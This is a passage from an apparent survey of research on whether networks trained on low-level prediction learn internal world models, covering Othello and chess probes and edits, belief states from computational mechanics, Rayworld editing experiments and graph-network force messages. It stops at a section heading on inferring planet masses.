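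On one account, the network assembles a board over its early and middle layers and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention step gathers information from earlier moves about which squares players have used. A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% after it. Some parts of the step gather only the current player's earlier moves, and others only the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear code for which discs the latest move had flipped. Removing this code for one flipped disc shifted the predictions toward the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors measured against those moves fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

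On the other account, the network relies on a large collection of rules of thumb, or heuristics, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 2024 of a neuron, a single unit in the nonlinear step of a layer. The neuron becomes active when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the encoded owner of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs", meaning the opponent of the player about to move. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since a disc on A4 may well have trapped the discs next to it, but it can be wrong. The new disc might have trapped others only along a diagonal, leaving B4 and C4 unchanged. Some other part of the network would then have to correct the mistake.

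Singh and colleagues searched automatically for rules that predict how active each neuron would be. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, trees no more than four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a specific pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs ending at one square.

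The researchers then tested whether the neurons did what their trees implied. For each playable square, they picked two different three-square patterns that would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons that matched one pattern and measured the effect on positions that contained only that pattern, with positions that contained only the other as controls. The method worked poorly on the 12 squares around the centre. On the remaining squares, the move lost at least nine-tenths of its probability in 34.4% of the matching positions and 7.9% of the controls. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in most of the matching positions, so the trees miss part of the mechanism.

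The two accounts are mostly compatible. Probes and edits show that the middle layers represent the board and that the predictions depend on it. Studying the neurons shows how the network computes that board and uses it to predict a move. Many of the rules in the later layers are about the board. Singh and colleagues describe the network as updating a board and then using it, and their trees worked about as well with the board that probes read from the network's activations as with the true board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model does not specify how a network arrives at its activations, so a board built from hundreds of rough rules can satisfy it.

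The rules count against the stronger claim that the network learned the flipping rule in the general form a person would give. A general rule would work equally well everywhere on the board and at every stage of the game, but the network's behaviour is less uniform. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and their probes became less accurate toward the end of the game. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough. The network's internal board still had some influence, because editing it after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to combine at least two methods.

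Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because that rate counts only the top-ranked move. Cao and colleagues also fed the network games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could tell these moves from legal ones, and could tell whether a player had used an occupied square, trapped no opposing discs or moved out of turn. So the activations also reflect whether a sequence follows the rules, although Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information.

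A 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues suggests that a network may encode some parts of the board more reliably than others. They took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the board. It often failed to recover the full board, but it recovered enough to determine the legal next moves. One would expect this if next-move prediction had favoured the details that affect the next move.

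### Other networks and other rules

Most of these findings come from one small type of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same games, ranging from GPT-2 to models with about seven billion weights. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves in a row, the models made errors 2.8% to 6.2% of the time. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did no better than the others, and often did worse.

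Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. On random games, the mapped activations had average cosine similarities of 73% to 97% with the real ones. They regard this as stronger evidence than probe results that language models represent the board. But the method compares the models with one another, not with the board, and two models could match simply because both encode the list of moves. The models had trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games, 27% to 38% of their predicted moves were illegal. The similarity was therefore already high when the models were still poor at predicting legal moves.

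Changing the rules is a more revealing test. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour, so if a move traps three discs, the middle one stays as it was. The same sequence of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

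The network represented the boards of the two games in largely the same way. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Edits based on one game's probe changed the predictions for the other game almost as well as edits based on that game's own probe. The representations differed most on squares where the two games were likely to disagree.

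The network used a small pathway from the fourth layer to the fifth to choose between the rules. Chawla and colleagues tested the pathway on lists of moves that fit both games, measuring the probability the network gave to next moves that would be legal in only one of them. Normally 48% of this probability went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the pathway one way raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%.

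Another pair of games had the same rules, but the second used a scrambled vocabulary, in which symbols stood for different squares than in the first. The similarity between the two sets of probe directions was 0.03 at first and 0.98 after Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible. Fitting a rotation also makes random directions more similar, but only to 0.68. The network had thus learned the same arrangement of board variables for both vocabularies.

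A third variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and lets players move next to any disc of their own. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to also fit the rules of ordinary Othello after ten moves. When they gave the network move lists that fit both sets of rules, a probe in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. In NoMidFlip, where both games often remain possible for many moves, the network maintained both boards. The network therefore kept track of a second possible board mainly when doing so would often improve its predictions.

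### Chess pieces

Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games had much less data than the one trained on random games, and its board was harder to read. This left open whether networks learn a board from real games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. The networks read games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted each next character. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, counting draws as half a win. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so it was not replaying games from memory.

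Karvonen fitted linear probes to classify each square as empty or holding one of the 12 kinds of piece, again labelling pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 74.7% in an untrained network of the same size.

For the edits, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the edit worked, the network's moves would be legal on a board without that piece. In 5,000 positions, the 16-layer network's moves were legal on such a board 40.5% of the time before the edit and 92.0% after it. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

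The 8-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board 41.0% of the time without an edit. Editing only the fifth layer raised this to 85.5%. Editing only the sixth gave 77.2% and only the fourth 73.4%, while the third and seventh helped much less. Editing the last layer barely changed the rate, at 42.5%, and editing either of the first two layers lowered it, to 7.7% for the first. Edits to the middle layers worked best, as Hazineh and colleagues had found in Othello.

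In a later chess study, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared such edits based on linear probes with edits based on sparse autoencoders. They reported success rates of 88% for the probes and 41% for the autoencoders. They also found that the same edits work at different points in a game if the board is the same, which suggests that the network encodes a position in a similar way however the players reached it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) offers 10 million games for training and testing networks on exact board tracking, but it supplies the board as a training target, so finding a board representation in those networks would not be evidence that low-level prediction produces one.

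The strongest recent evidence against a reliable internal board comes from *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, which examines 24 chess networks. The best made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. The researchers then had each network play an opponent that always moved legally but chose the moves most likely to draw an illegal reply. A network trained only to predict moves in 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of these contests. A similar network trained on 16 million human games did so in 66.7% of contests that began with 20 random moves and 86.4% of those that began with 60.

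The networks often made these mistakes even though a probe could read the position correctly. In another set of contests, the opponent picked moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. When the network trained on human games then made an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19.3% of the time. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the network made it anyway. The study also found that the directions in the activations that mattered to the probe were almost unrelated to those that mattered to the next prediction. It concludes that in most of the networks the board a probe extracts has no causal role in predicting moves.

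That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the probes in this study read only the last layer. Karvonen's edits also stopped working by the last layer, although edits to the middle layers of the same network had a large effect. The contests do show that these networks don't reliably turn a position into legal moves. Either the later layers sometimes don't use the board representation, or they apply the rules incorrectly. Both would fit a network that relies on many local rules.

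Researchers have also looked for concepts that involve several pieces, such as pins. A piece is pinned when moving it would expose its own king to attack. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that a linear probe on a large chess transformer detects pins much better than probes given the raw board, an untrained network's activations or random labels. Changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the network's estimate of who was winning, but two control tests weakened the evidence that this effect was specific to pins. The network also learned to evaluate positions, a richer task than predicting the next move.

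### Player skill

Human games, unlike random ones, reflect the players' skill, so Karvonen could look for an estimate of skill inside the network. Chess sites measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses. Two players with very different ratings can reach the same position and have the same legal moves, but they are likely to choose different ones. A network can therefore predict human moves better by estimating the players' skill, though it would not need that estimate just to list the legal moves.

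Skill is still a hidden state, because the process that produced the data includes the players as well as the board. A skill estimate is also somewhat like a coarse summary, because it condenses evidence from many moves into a single quantity, while a board state specifies where each piece stands.

Karvonen trained a linear probe to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions from turns 25 to 35. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained one. The skill probe was most accurate at the final layer, while the board probes peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and candidate moves while estimating skill, then uses the skill estimate to select a move.

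To test whether the network used the estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Adding or subtracting this vector changed how well the 16-layer network scored against Stockfish:

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
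| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network still made legal moves more than 98% of the time after these edits, so illegal moves were not the main cause of its worse results. The gain after random moves was plausibly large because random moves look like the play of a weak player, and a network trained to continue the game in the same style should predict more weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector seems to have offset this low estimate of skill and restored part of the network's ability.

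The evidence for a skill variable is less exact than the evidence for the board. Karvonen could check precisely whether removing a piece had the right effect, because the rules determine which moves are legal in the resulting position. Edits to skill can't be checked this way, since the rules don't determine which move a player rated 300 points higher would make. The skill vector might also encode other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as their openings or the positions they tend to reach by turn 25.

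## What prediction requires a network to store

The Othello networks encode a board because the legal moves depend on it, and the chess networks estimate skill because strong and weak players choose different moves. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of statistical physics, generalizes this reasoning. For any source of data, it defines the minimum information about the past that a perfect predictor must keep.

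### Causal states

Call the record of everything observed so far a history. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories *h* and *h*′ in the same causal state when they give every possible future the same probability:

*h* ~ *h*′ if and only if P(future | *h*) = P(future | *h*′).

A causal state is a set of histories that all give the same probabilities for the whole sequence of later observations, not only the next one. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a predictor given only the causal state does as well as one given the full history. They also prove that any other summary of the history that predicts equally well either matches the causal states or splits them into smaller groups, apart from histories with zero probability.

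The causal state can be coarser than the state of the program that produces the data. Suppose a simulator repeatedly counts from 0 to 3 and outputs "red" for even numbers and "blue" for odd ones. It has four states, but the outputs that follow a 0 are the same as those that follow a 2, so there are only two causal states. A network can predict the colours perfectly without distinguishing 0 from 2, and further training would not push it to do so.

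If the simulator's state contains everything the later output depends on, the causal state never needs to be finer than the simulator's state. Two histories that lead to the same simulator state have the same future, so they belong to the same causal state.

The history often leaves the simulator's state uncertain. An observer can then at most assign a probability to each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state. Two histories with the same belief state lead to the same predictions about the future, so the causal states can't be finer than the belief states.

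### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Let *b*(*i*) be the observer's probability that the process is in state *i*, *E*(*i*, *x*) the probability that state *i* emits symbol *x*, and *T*(*i*, *j*) the probability of moving from *i* to *j*. After the observer sees *x*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

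*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) *E*(*i*, *x*) *T*(*i*, *j*) / Σᵢ *b*(*i*) *E*(*i*, *x*).

For example, a process might have two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.75 in state A and 0.25 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. At the start, an observer gives each state a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the first symbol is a 1. State A had a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of being the current state and producing it, and B had a 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 chance. The probability that the process was in A is therefore 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. Allowing for a switch, the probability that it is in A now is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The next symbol is then a 1 with probability 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. Repeating the calculation for a second symbol gives the last two rows:

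| Symbols so far | Probability of A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

The last two histories contain the same symbols but lead to different predictions, so a count of the symbols isn't enough. As the sequence gets longer, the belief can take more and more values. Each value gives a different prediction and so is a separate causal state. A perfect predictor therefore has to store a precise number, even though a program that generates this data needs to store only A or B.

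Training usually scores a network only on the next symbol, but to predict well the network needs to store more than next-symbol probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) show why in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a simple process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next, so the chance is again 50%, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0. A predictor that treated the two situations alike would predict that later symbol less accurately.

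This argument applies most strictly to recurrent networks, whose only record of earlier symbols is their running memory. A transformer can reread the earlier symbols at every step, so it could in principle compute the distinction when it needs it instead of storing it.

### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs, and its predictions reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also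 worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, each belief corresponds to a different set of next-symbol probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the network stores more than those probabilities. The researchers therefore trained another network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, and many of them give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs followed the distances between the beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but followed the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

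The regression could recover these beliefs only from the activations of all layers together. The final layer needs to supply just the next-symbol probabilities, so it can drop distinctions that matter only for later symbols. Experiments show that trained networks represent the beliefs linearly, but the theory doesn't require this. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

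The 2024 study did not test whether the network used its beliefs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network. An ordinary least-squares probe, like the one in the 2024 study, read the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions barely affected the predictions. The researchers then fitted ridge probes, which penalize large weights, and chose the penalty that made the edits work best. The resulting probe had about 40 times the reading error, but its edits mostly changed the predictions as intended. The error of the edited predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002.

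The difference comes from directions in which the activations hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues show that the probe's weight on each independent direction of variation is

*w* = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty).

Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while another has a covariance of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.000000001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.5 and 1,000, so the second direction dominates even though it barely varies. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.0001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. An edit can therefore fail because of a problem with the probe.

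Another follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), examined how networks arrange several beliefs at once. It combined the outputs of five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into single symbols. A joint belief about all five would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network's activations varied mostly in about 11 dimensions. When the researchers added noise that made separate beliefs less accurate, the activations of networks still went through a stage with about 10 dimensions before spreading into more. Training can favour a simple arrangement, at least for a time, even when that arrangement predicts less well.

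In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found that a network stored separate beliefs about two agents that respond to each other. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the network's predictions roughly 98% of the way to the correct new ones, but the method didn't work for every process they tried.

Language models can also track hidden states in data they encounter only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs (the probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols so far) with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-symbol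 probabilities did. Inserting a different belief into the activations moved the output toward the predictions that belief implies. Balcells and colleagues caution that this effect could come from the part of the belief that determines the next symbol.

The result was weaker in more natural data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a linear reading of a planted eight-state variable had an R² of 0.49. It identified the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

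### The same network in different worlds

Brodjian and colleagues tested how the data source affects whether a hidden state can be edited. They trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million weights, in a series of artificial worlds, changing only the rules or what the network could observe. Every network closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible prediction, so poor prediction can't explain the failed edits.

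Four of the worlds were versions of Othello:

| Rules | Where a player may place a disc | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Where it traps opposing discs | They flip (2.2 per move on average) |
| Adjacent, with flips | Next to any disc of the player's own colour, diagonals included | They flip (0.27 per move) |
| Adjacent, no flips | Next to any disc of the player's own colour, diagonals included | They keep their colour |
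| Standard, no flips | Where it traps opposing discs | They keep their colour |

With standard placement and no flips, a disc's square determines its colour in every game. The four starting discs alternate in colour like a checkerboard, and each legal move continues the pattern.

The other worlds were versions of Rayworld, in which two discs move at constant velocity across a flat, trapezoidal area without colliding. An observer at one end sees them as a one-dimensional image. In the standard version, the image has 128 pixels, one for each ray cast by the observer. A pixel has the value 0.4 or 0.8, depending on which disc its ray hits first, or 0 if the ray hits neither. The image does not show depth directly, but a nearer disc covers more pixels and can hide the other one. The simulator's state consists of two coordinates and two velocity components for each disc, or eight numbers in total.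 The network receives only the images and predicts the next one.

In Othello, the researchers changed the encoded colour of one disc after 20 moves. In Rayworld, they moved one disc to a new position without changing its velocity.

Brodjian and colleagues scored each edit's effect on the next prediction with an edit index and an edit fidelity. The edit index covers only the part of the output that should change. It is −1 if the prediction matches the original world and +1 if it matches the edited one. For example, if the prediction's error is 4 against the original world and 1 against the edited world, the index is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Edit fidelity covers the whole output and measures what fraction of the error the edit removes. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect, 0 if the edit leaves the error unchanged, and negative if the edit increases the error. They counted an edit as successful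 if the index was at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25.

Two of the three editing methods rely on probes: the single edit along a linear probe's directions, and gradient steering with a nonlinear probe. The third uses an inverse map, a small network that takes the simulator's state as input and outputs the activations that usually accompany it. The researchers trained this map on ordinary pairs of states and activations, never on the results of edits. To make an edit, they gave it the desired state and replaced the activations at one layer with its output. This method can show that a network responds correctly to a new state even when moving the activations along a probe's directions cannot produce that state.

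The table gives each method's best edit index. Without an edit, the index was between −0.98 and −0.89.

| World and variable | Linear probe skill | Linear-probe edit | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent without flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
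| Othello, standard without flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, positions | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays, positions | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays, appearance categories | 0.935 | +0.38 | +0.46 | +0.87 |

How well a probe could read a variable did not predict whether the researchers could edit it. In standard Othello without flips, a probe read the board perfectly even from an untrained network, yet no method could edit the board in the trained network. The network needs only the occupied squares to predict every legal move, and the probe can compute the disc colours from the same information. No training game contains a disc of the wrong colour for its square, so the network had no chance to learn the answer that counts as correct in the test.

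With adjacent placement and no flips, colour does affect the legal moves, yet all three methods failed at first. An inverse map fitted only to positions 20 moves into the game succeeded, with an index of +0.86. It also worked a few moves earlier or later when the same player was to move, but failed whenever it was the other player's turn. The network therefore seems to encode the colours differently depending on whose turn it is, rather than in one format throughout the game.

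### Rendering without positions

In Rayworld, edits made with the inverse map could move a disc in the predicted image, so the later layers could respond to a new position. Brodjian and colleagues edited one layer at a time to find out why probe edits could not do the same.

In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeded only at the fourth and fifth layers. When the researchers stopped each position from reading earlier ones in the seventh layer and beyond, the network's predictions barely changed, but doing so from the fifth layer onward clearly harmed them. Both results support Hazineh and colleagues' suggestion that the network finishes computing the board in its middle layers.

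Rayworld had no comparable stage. The inverse map's index rose steadily from +0.06 after the first layer to +0.59 after the sixth. When the researchers fed each layer's activations directly into the network's output step, a rough version of the next image appeared by the third layer and most of the detail by the fifth. They propose that the early layers shift the recent images, that the later layers refine the result, and that the network never computes the discs' two-dimensional positions. If so, the inverse map works because it inserts a partly finished image.

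This is a plausible shortcut, since a disc that has moved slightly to the left in the last few images will usually do so again. It also fits the results for appearance categories, which group all positions that produce the same image of a disc. Probe edits worked better with these categories than with exact positions. Evenly spaced categories, which ignore the image, also helped gradient steering, but less. The gain therefore came partly from using categories at all and partly from matching them to the image.

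The evidence that the network never forms positions is weaker, because it rests on failed edits. The linear position probes used least squares, the method that gave misleading directions for the Mess3 edits. Brodjian and colleagues also tried directions that measure how the average activations change with position. These avoid the problem of choosing directions along which activations barely vary, but they failed too, as did the nonlinear probes. A faulty probe is therefore a less likely explanation, though a ridge probe tuned to make edits work might still do better.

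### Preparing for an unknown viewpoint

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with a version of causal states that includes inputs from outside, such as a choice of camera position. They take it from *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). Two histories now belong together only if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future inputs:

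*h* ~ *h*′ if and only if P(future observations | *h*, *u*) = P(future observations | *h*′, *u*) for every input sequence *u*.

Each additional input sequence adds a condition that histories must meet to share a causal state, so it can split causal states but never merge them. For example, two arrangements of discs might look the same from the front but different from the side. A predictor needs to distinguish them only if it might have to predict the side view.

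The researchers tested this by changing the viewpoint from one image to the next. The network first processed an image without being told the next viewpoint. It then received the viewpoint and had to predict the new image using only what it had computed at the step before. Those activations therefore had to serve any viewpoint. The table gives the edit index for positions in 8-ray images:

| Training | Linear-probe edit | Gradient steering |
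|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Changing viewpoint, prediction from the previous step only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Changing viewpoint, prediction from the whole history | −0.79 | −0.61 |

The first change made failed edits succeed, raising the fidelity of the linear-probe edit from 0.00 to 0.41. The gain disappeared when the network had access to the whole history after it received the viewpoint, because it no longer had to prepare a summary in advance. Giving the network five fixed views at once made positions easier to read, but both kinds of probe edit still failed, while the inverse map succeeded. With 128 rays, the changing viewpoint raised the linear-probe index only from −0.02 to +0.20, still a failure by the study's standard.

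Unlike the original network, the successful one had a changing viewpoint and had to pass everything through a single step. The comparison doesn't include a network with the same restriction but a fixed viewpoint, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Causal states alone also don't explain the failures in 128-ray Rayworld. A nonlinear probe read the discs' positions and velocities there almost perfectly, so most of the information was present. Causal states specify which information a predictor needs, but not whether the network stores it as coordinates, as a partial image or in some other form.

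The study measured only the next prediction after an edit. In standard Rayworld, a single edit with the inverse map scored +0.61 in a sample of 32 cases, but the index fell to −0.63 one step later because the network read the unedited images again. The researchers could make an edit last by rewriting the earlier images to match it, but this required running the discs' simple motion backward. They used only one type of network at one depth, in worlds with a single board or two discs. Some worlds may have been harder to edit for reasons unrelated to how the network stores their state.

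Even so, the theory and the experiments support the general rule that training on prediction favours a distinction only if it affects something the network may later have to predict. In the vault example, training would not favour distinguishing the diamond from a fake unless later camera images could reveal the swap, for example by showing what happens when someone scratches the stone.

The rule doesn't by itself favour coarse summaries. In the Game of Life, two grids share a causal state if they produce the same next grid, so a perfect predictor must keep every detail that changes the next grid. It doesn't need a separate variable for a glider unless limits on computation make one useful.

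## Forces and masses in networks trained on particle and planet positions

A network that predicts how planets move has to account for gravity, but it doesn't need a variable for force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force, and either description gives good predictions. Researchers have trained networks on the positions of particles and planets and looked for force and mass in the networks' internal variables. They found these quantities most clearly in networks designed with a component that could represent them.

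### How a graph network simulator works

A graph network is a neural network that computes with a set of objects and the links between them. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, used one to simulate water, sand and a sticky material called goop, each made of up to about 20,000 particles. For every time step, their simulator does the following:

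1. It creates a node for each particle, with 128 numbers computed from the particle's last five velocities and its material.
2. It links particles that are closer together than a fixed radius. Each link also gets 128 numbers, computed from the distance and direction between the two particles.
3. For each link, a small network combines the link's numbers with those of its two particles to produce a message.
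4. Each node adds up the messages it receives, and another small network uses the sum to update the node's numbers. The simulator repeats steps 3 and 4 several times, so effects can spread beyond immediate neighbours.
5. A final small network turns each node's numbers into a predicted acceleration.
6. A fixed formula adds the acceleration to the particle's velocity, and the new velocity to its position.

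The network is trained to predict acceleration, which the researchers calculate from recorded positions. Because the formula in step 6 is fixed, predicting the acceleration is equivalent to predicting the next position, so this is low-level prediction. Training covers only single steps. To simulate a longer period, the network takes its own predictions as input, for up to 2,000 steps in these experiments. Small errors would then build up, so Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues add noise to the velocities during training to make the network more robust to such errors.

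### Messages that match forces

Cranmer and colleagues used a simpler graph network with a single round of messages between all pairs of particles. If *v*ᵢ holds the position, velocity, mass and charge of particle *i*, the network computes

message from *j* to *i*: *e*ᵢⱼ = φᵉ(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

sum of messages: *ē*ᵢ = Σⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ

acceleration: *a*ᵢ = φᵛ(*v*ᵢ, *ē*ᵢ),

where φᵉ and φᵛ are small networks that training adjusts. A physics student would follow the same steps: work out the force from each other particle, add the forces, and divide by the mass. But the design doesn't require the messages to be forces. A message can contain 100 numbers, while a force in two dimensions has only two components.

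Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument for when messages should match forces. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. With one neighbour, φᵛ must turn that neighbour's message into its force, so φᵛ(*e*₁) = *f*₁. With two neighbours, φᵛ receives only the sum of the messages and must output the sum of the forces:

φᵛ(*e*₁ + *e*₂) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ = φᵛ(*e*₁) + φᵛ(*e*₂).

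The only continuous functions with this property are linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force has components, the linear function can also be reversed, so the message must be a linear function of the force. A message containing the square of a one-dimensional force, for example, would not work. Forces of 1 and 7 total 8, and forces of 5 and 5 total 10, but the squares add up to 50 in both cases.

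A linear mixture is also the most one can expect, because training does not favour one mixture over another. If the force is (*x*, *y*), a message of (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*) works just as well. For example, forces of (3, 1) and (1, 2) produce the messages (4, 2) and (3, −1), which add up to (7, 1). The network can recover the correct total force, (4, 3), by taking half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers.

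The researchers tested this argument by training networks with different limits on their messages. In one design each message held 100 unrestricted numbers, in another it held only as many numbers as there were dimensions, and in a third it held 100 numbers but training penalised their total size, which pushes most of them toward zero. The table gives results for two-dimensional simulations. The first figure in each cell is R², the share of variation in the main message components explained by a weighted sum of the true force components. The figure in brackets is the network's prediction error, which is comparable only within a row.

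| Simulated force | 100 numbers, no limit | Two numbers | 100 numbers, size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 (0.047) | 1.000 (0.046) | 1.000 (0.045) |
| Attraction falling as 1/*r* | 0.000 (0.077) | 1.000 (0.069) | 1.000 (0.079) |
| Attraction falling as 1/*r*² | 0.004 (1.6) | 0.993 (1.6) | 0.990 (1.2) |
| Electric charges | 0.016 (49) | 0.947 (50) | 0.004 (52) |

The networks without a limit on their messages predicted about as well as the others, but their main message components were almost unrelated to force. Even the size penalty failed to produce force-like messages for electric charges, and this failure had little effect on the prediction error. Accurate prediction was therefore not enough to produce force-like messages.

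In the networks without a limit, the messages probably still contained the force, along with other content that φᵛ did not use. The R² figures measure how much of a message the force explains, not whether a probe could read the force from all 100 numbers. By the argument above, φᵛ must read out the force almost linearly if the network predicts well.

Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a search through many possible formulas for one that is both short and accurate, to describe the messages. Across eight combinations of force and dimension, the search recovered the correct law every time for the narrow messages, six times for the penalised ones, and never for those without a limit. For one component of the messages under three-dimensional inverse-square attraction, it found

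(0.021 Δ*x* *m*₂ − 0.077 Δ*y* *m*₂) / *r*³,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the particles' separations along two axes, *r* is the distance between them and *m*₂ is the sender's mass. Dividing a separation by *r*³ gives a direction times 1/*r*², as expected. The receiver's mass is missing, so this message encodes the force per unit of the receiver's mass, or the sender's contribution to the acceleration. The argument allows this, because φᵛ also receives the particle's own mass.

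Cranmer and colleagues also used the same data to train a network that had to compute a total energy as a sum over particles and pairs, and then derive the motion from how that energy changes with position and momentum. Its pair terms matched potential energy, such as *q*₁*q*₂/*r* for charges *q*₁ and *q*₂, instead of force. The data were compatible with either quantity, and the network's design determined which one appeared in the pair terms.

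### Inferring the masses of planets

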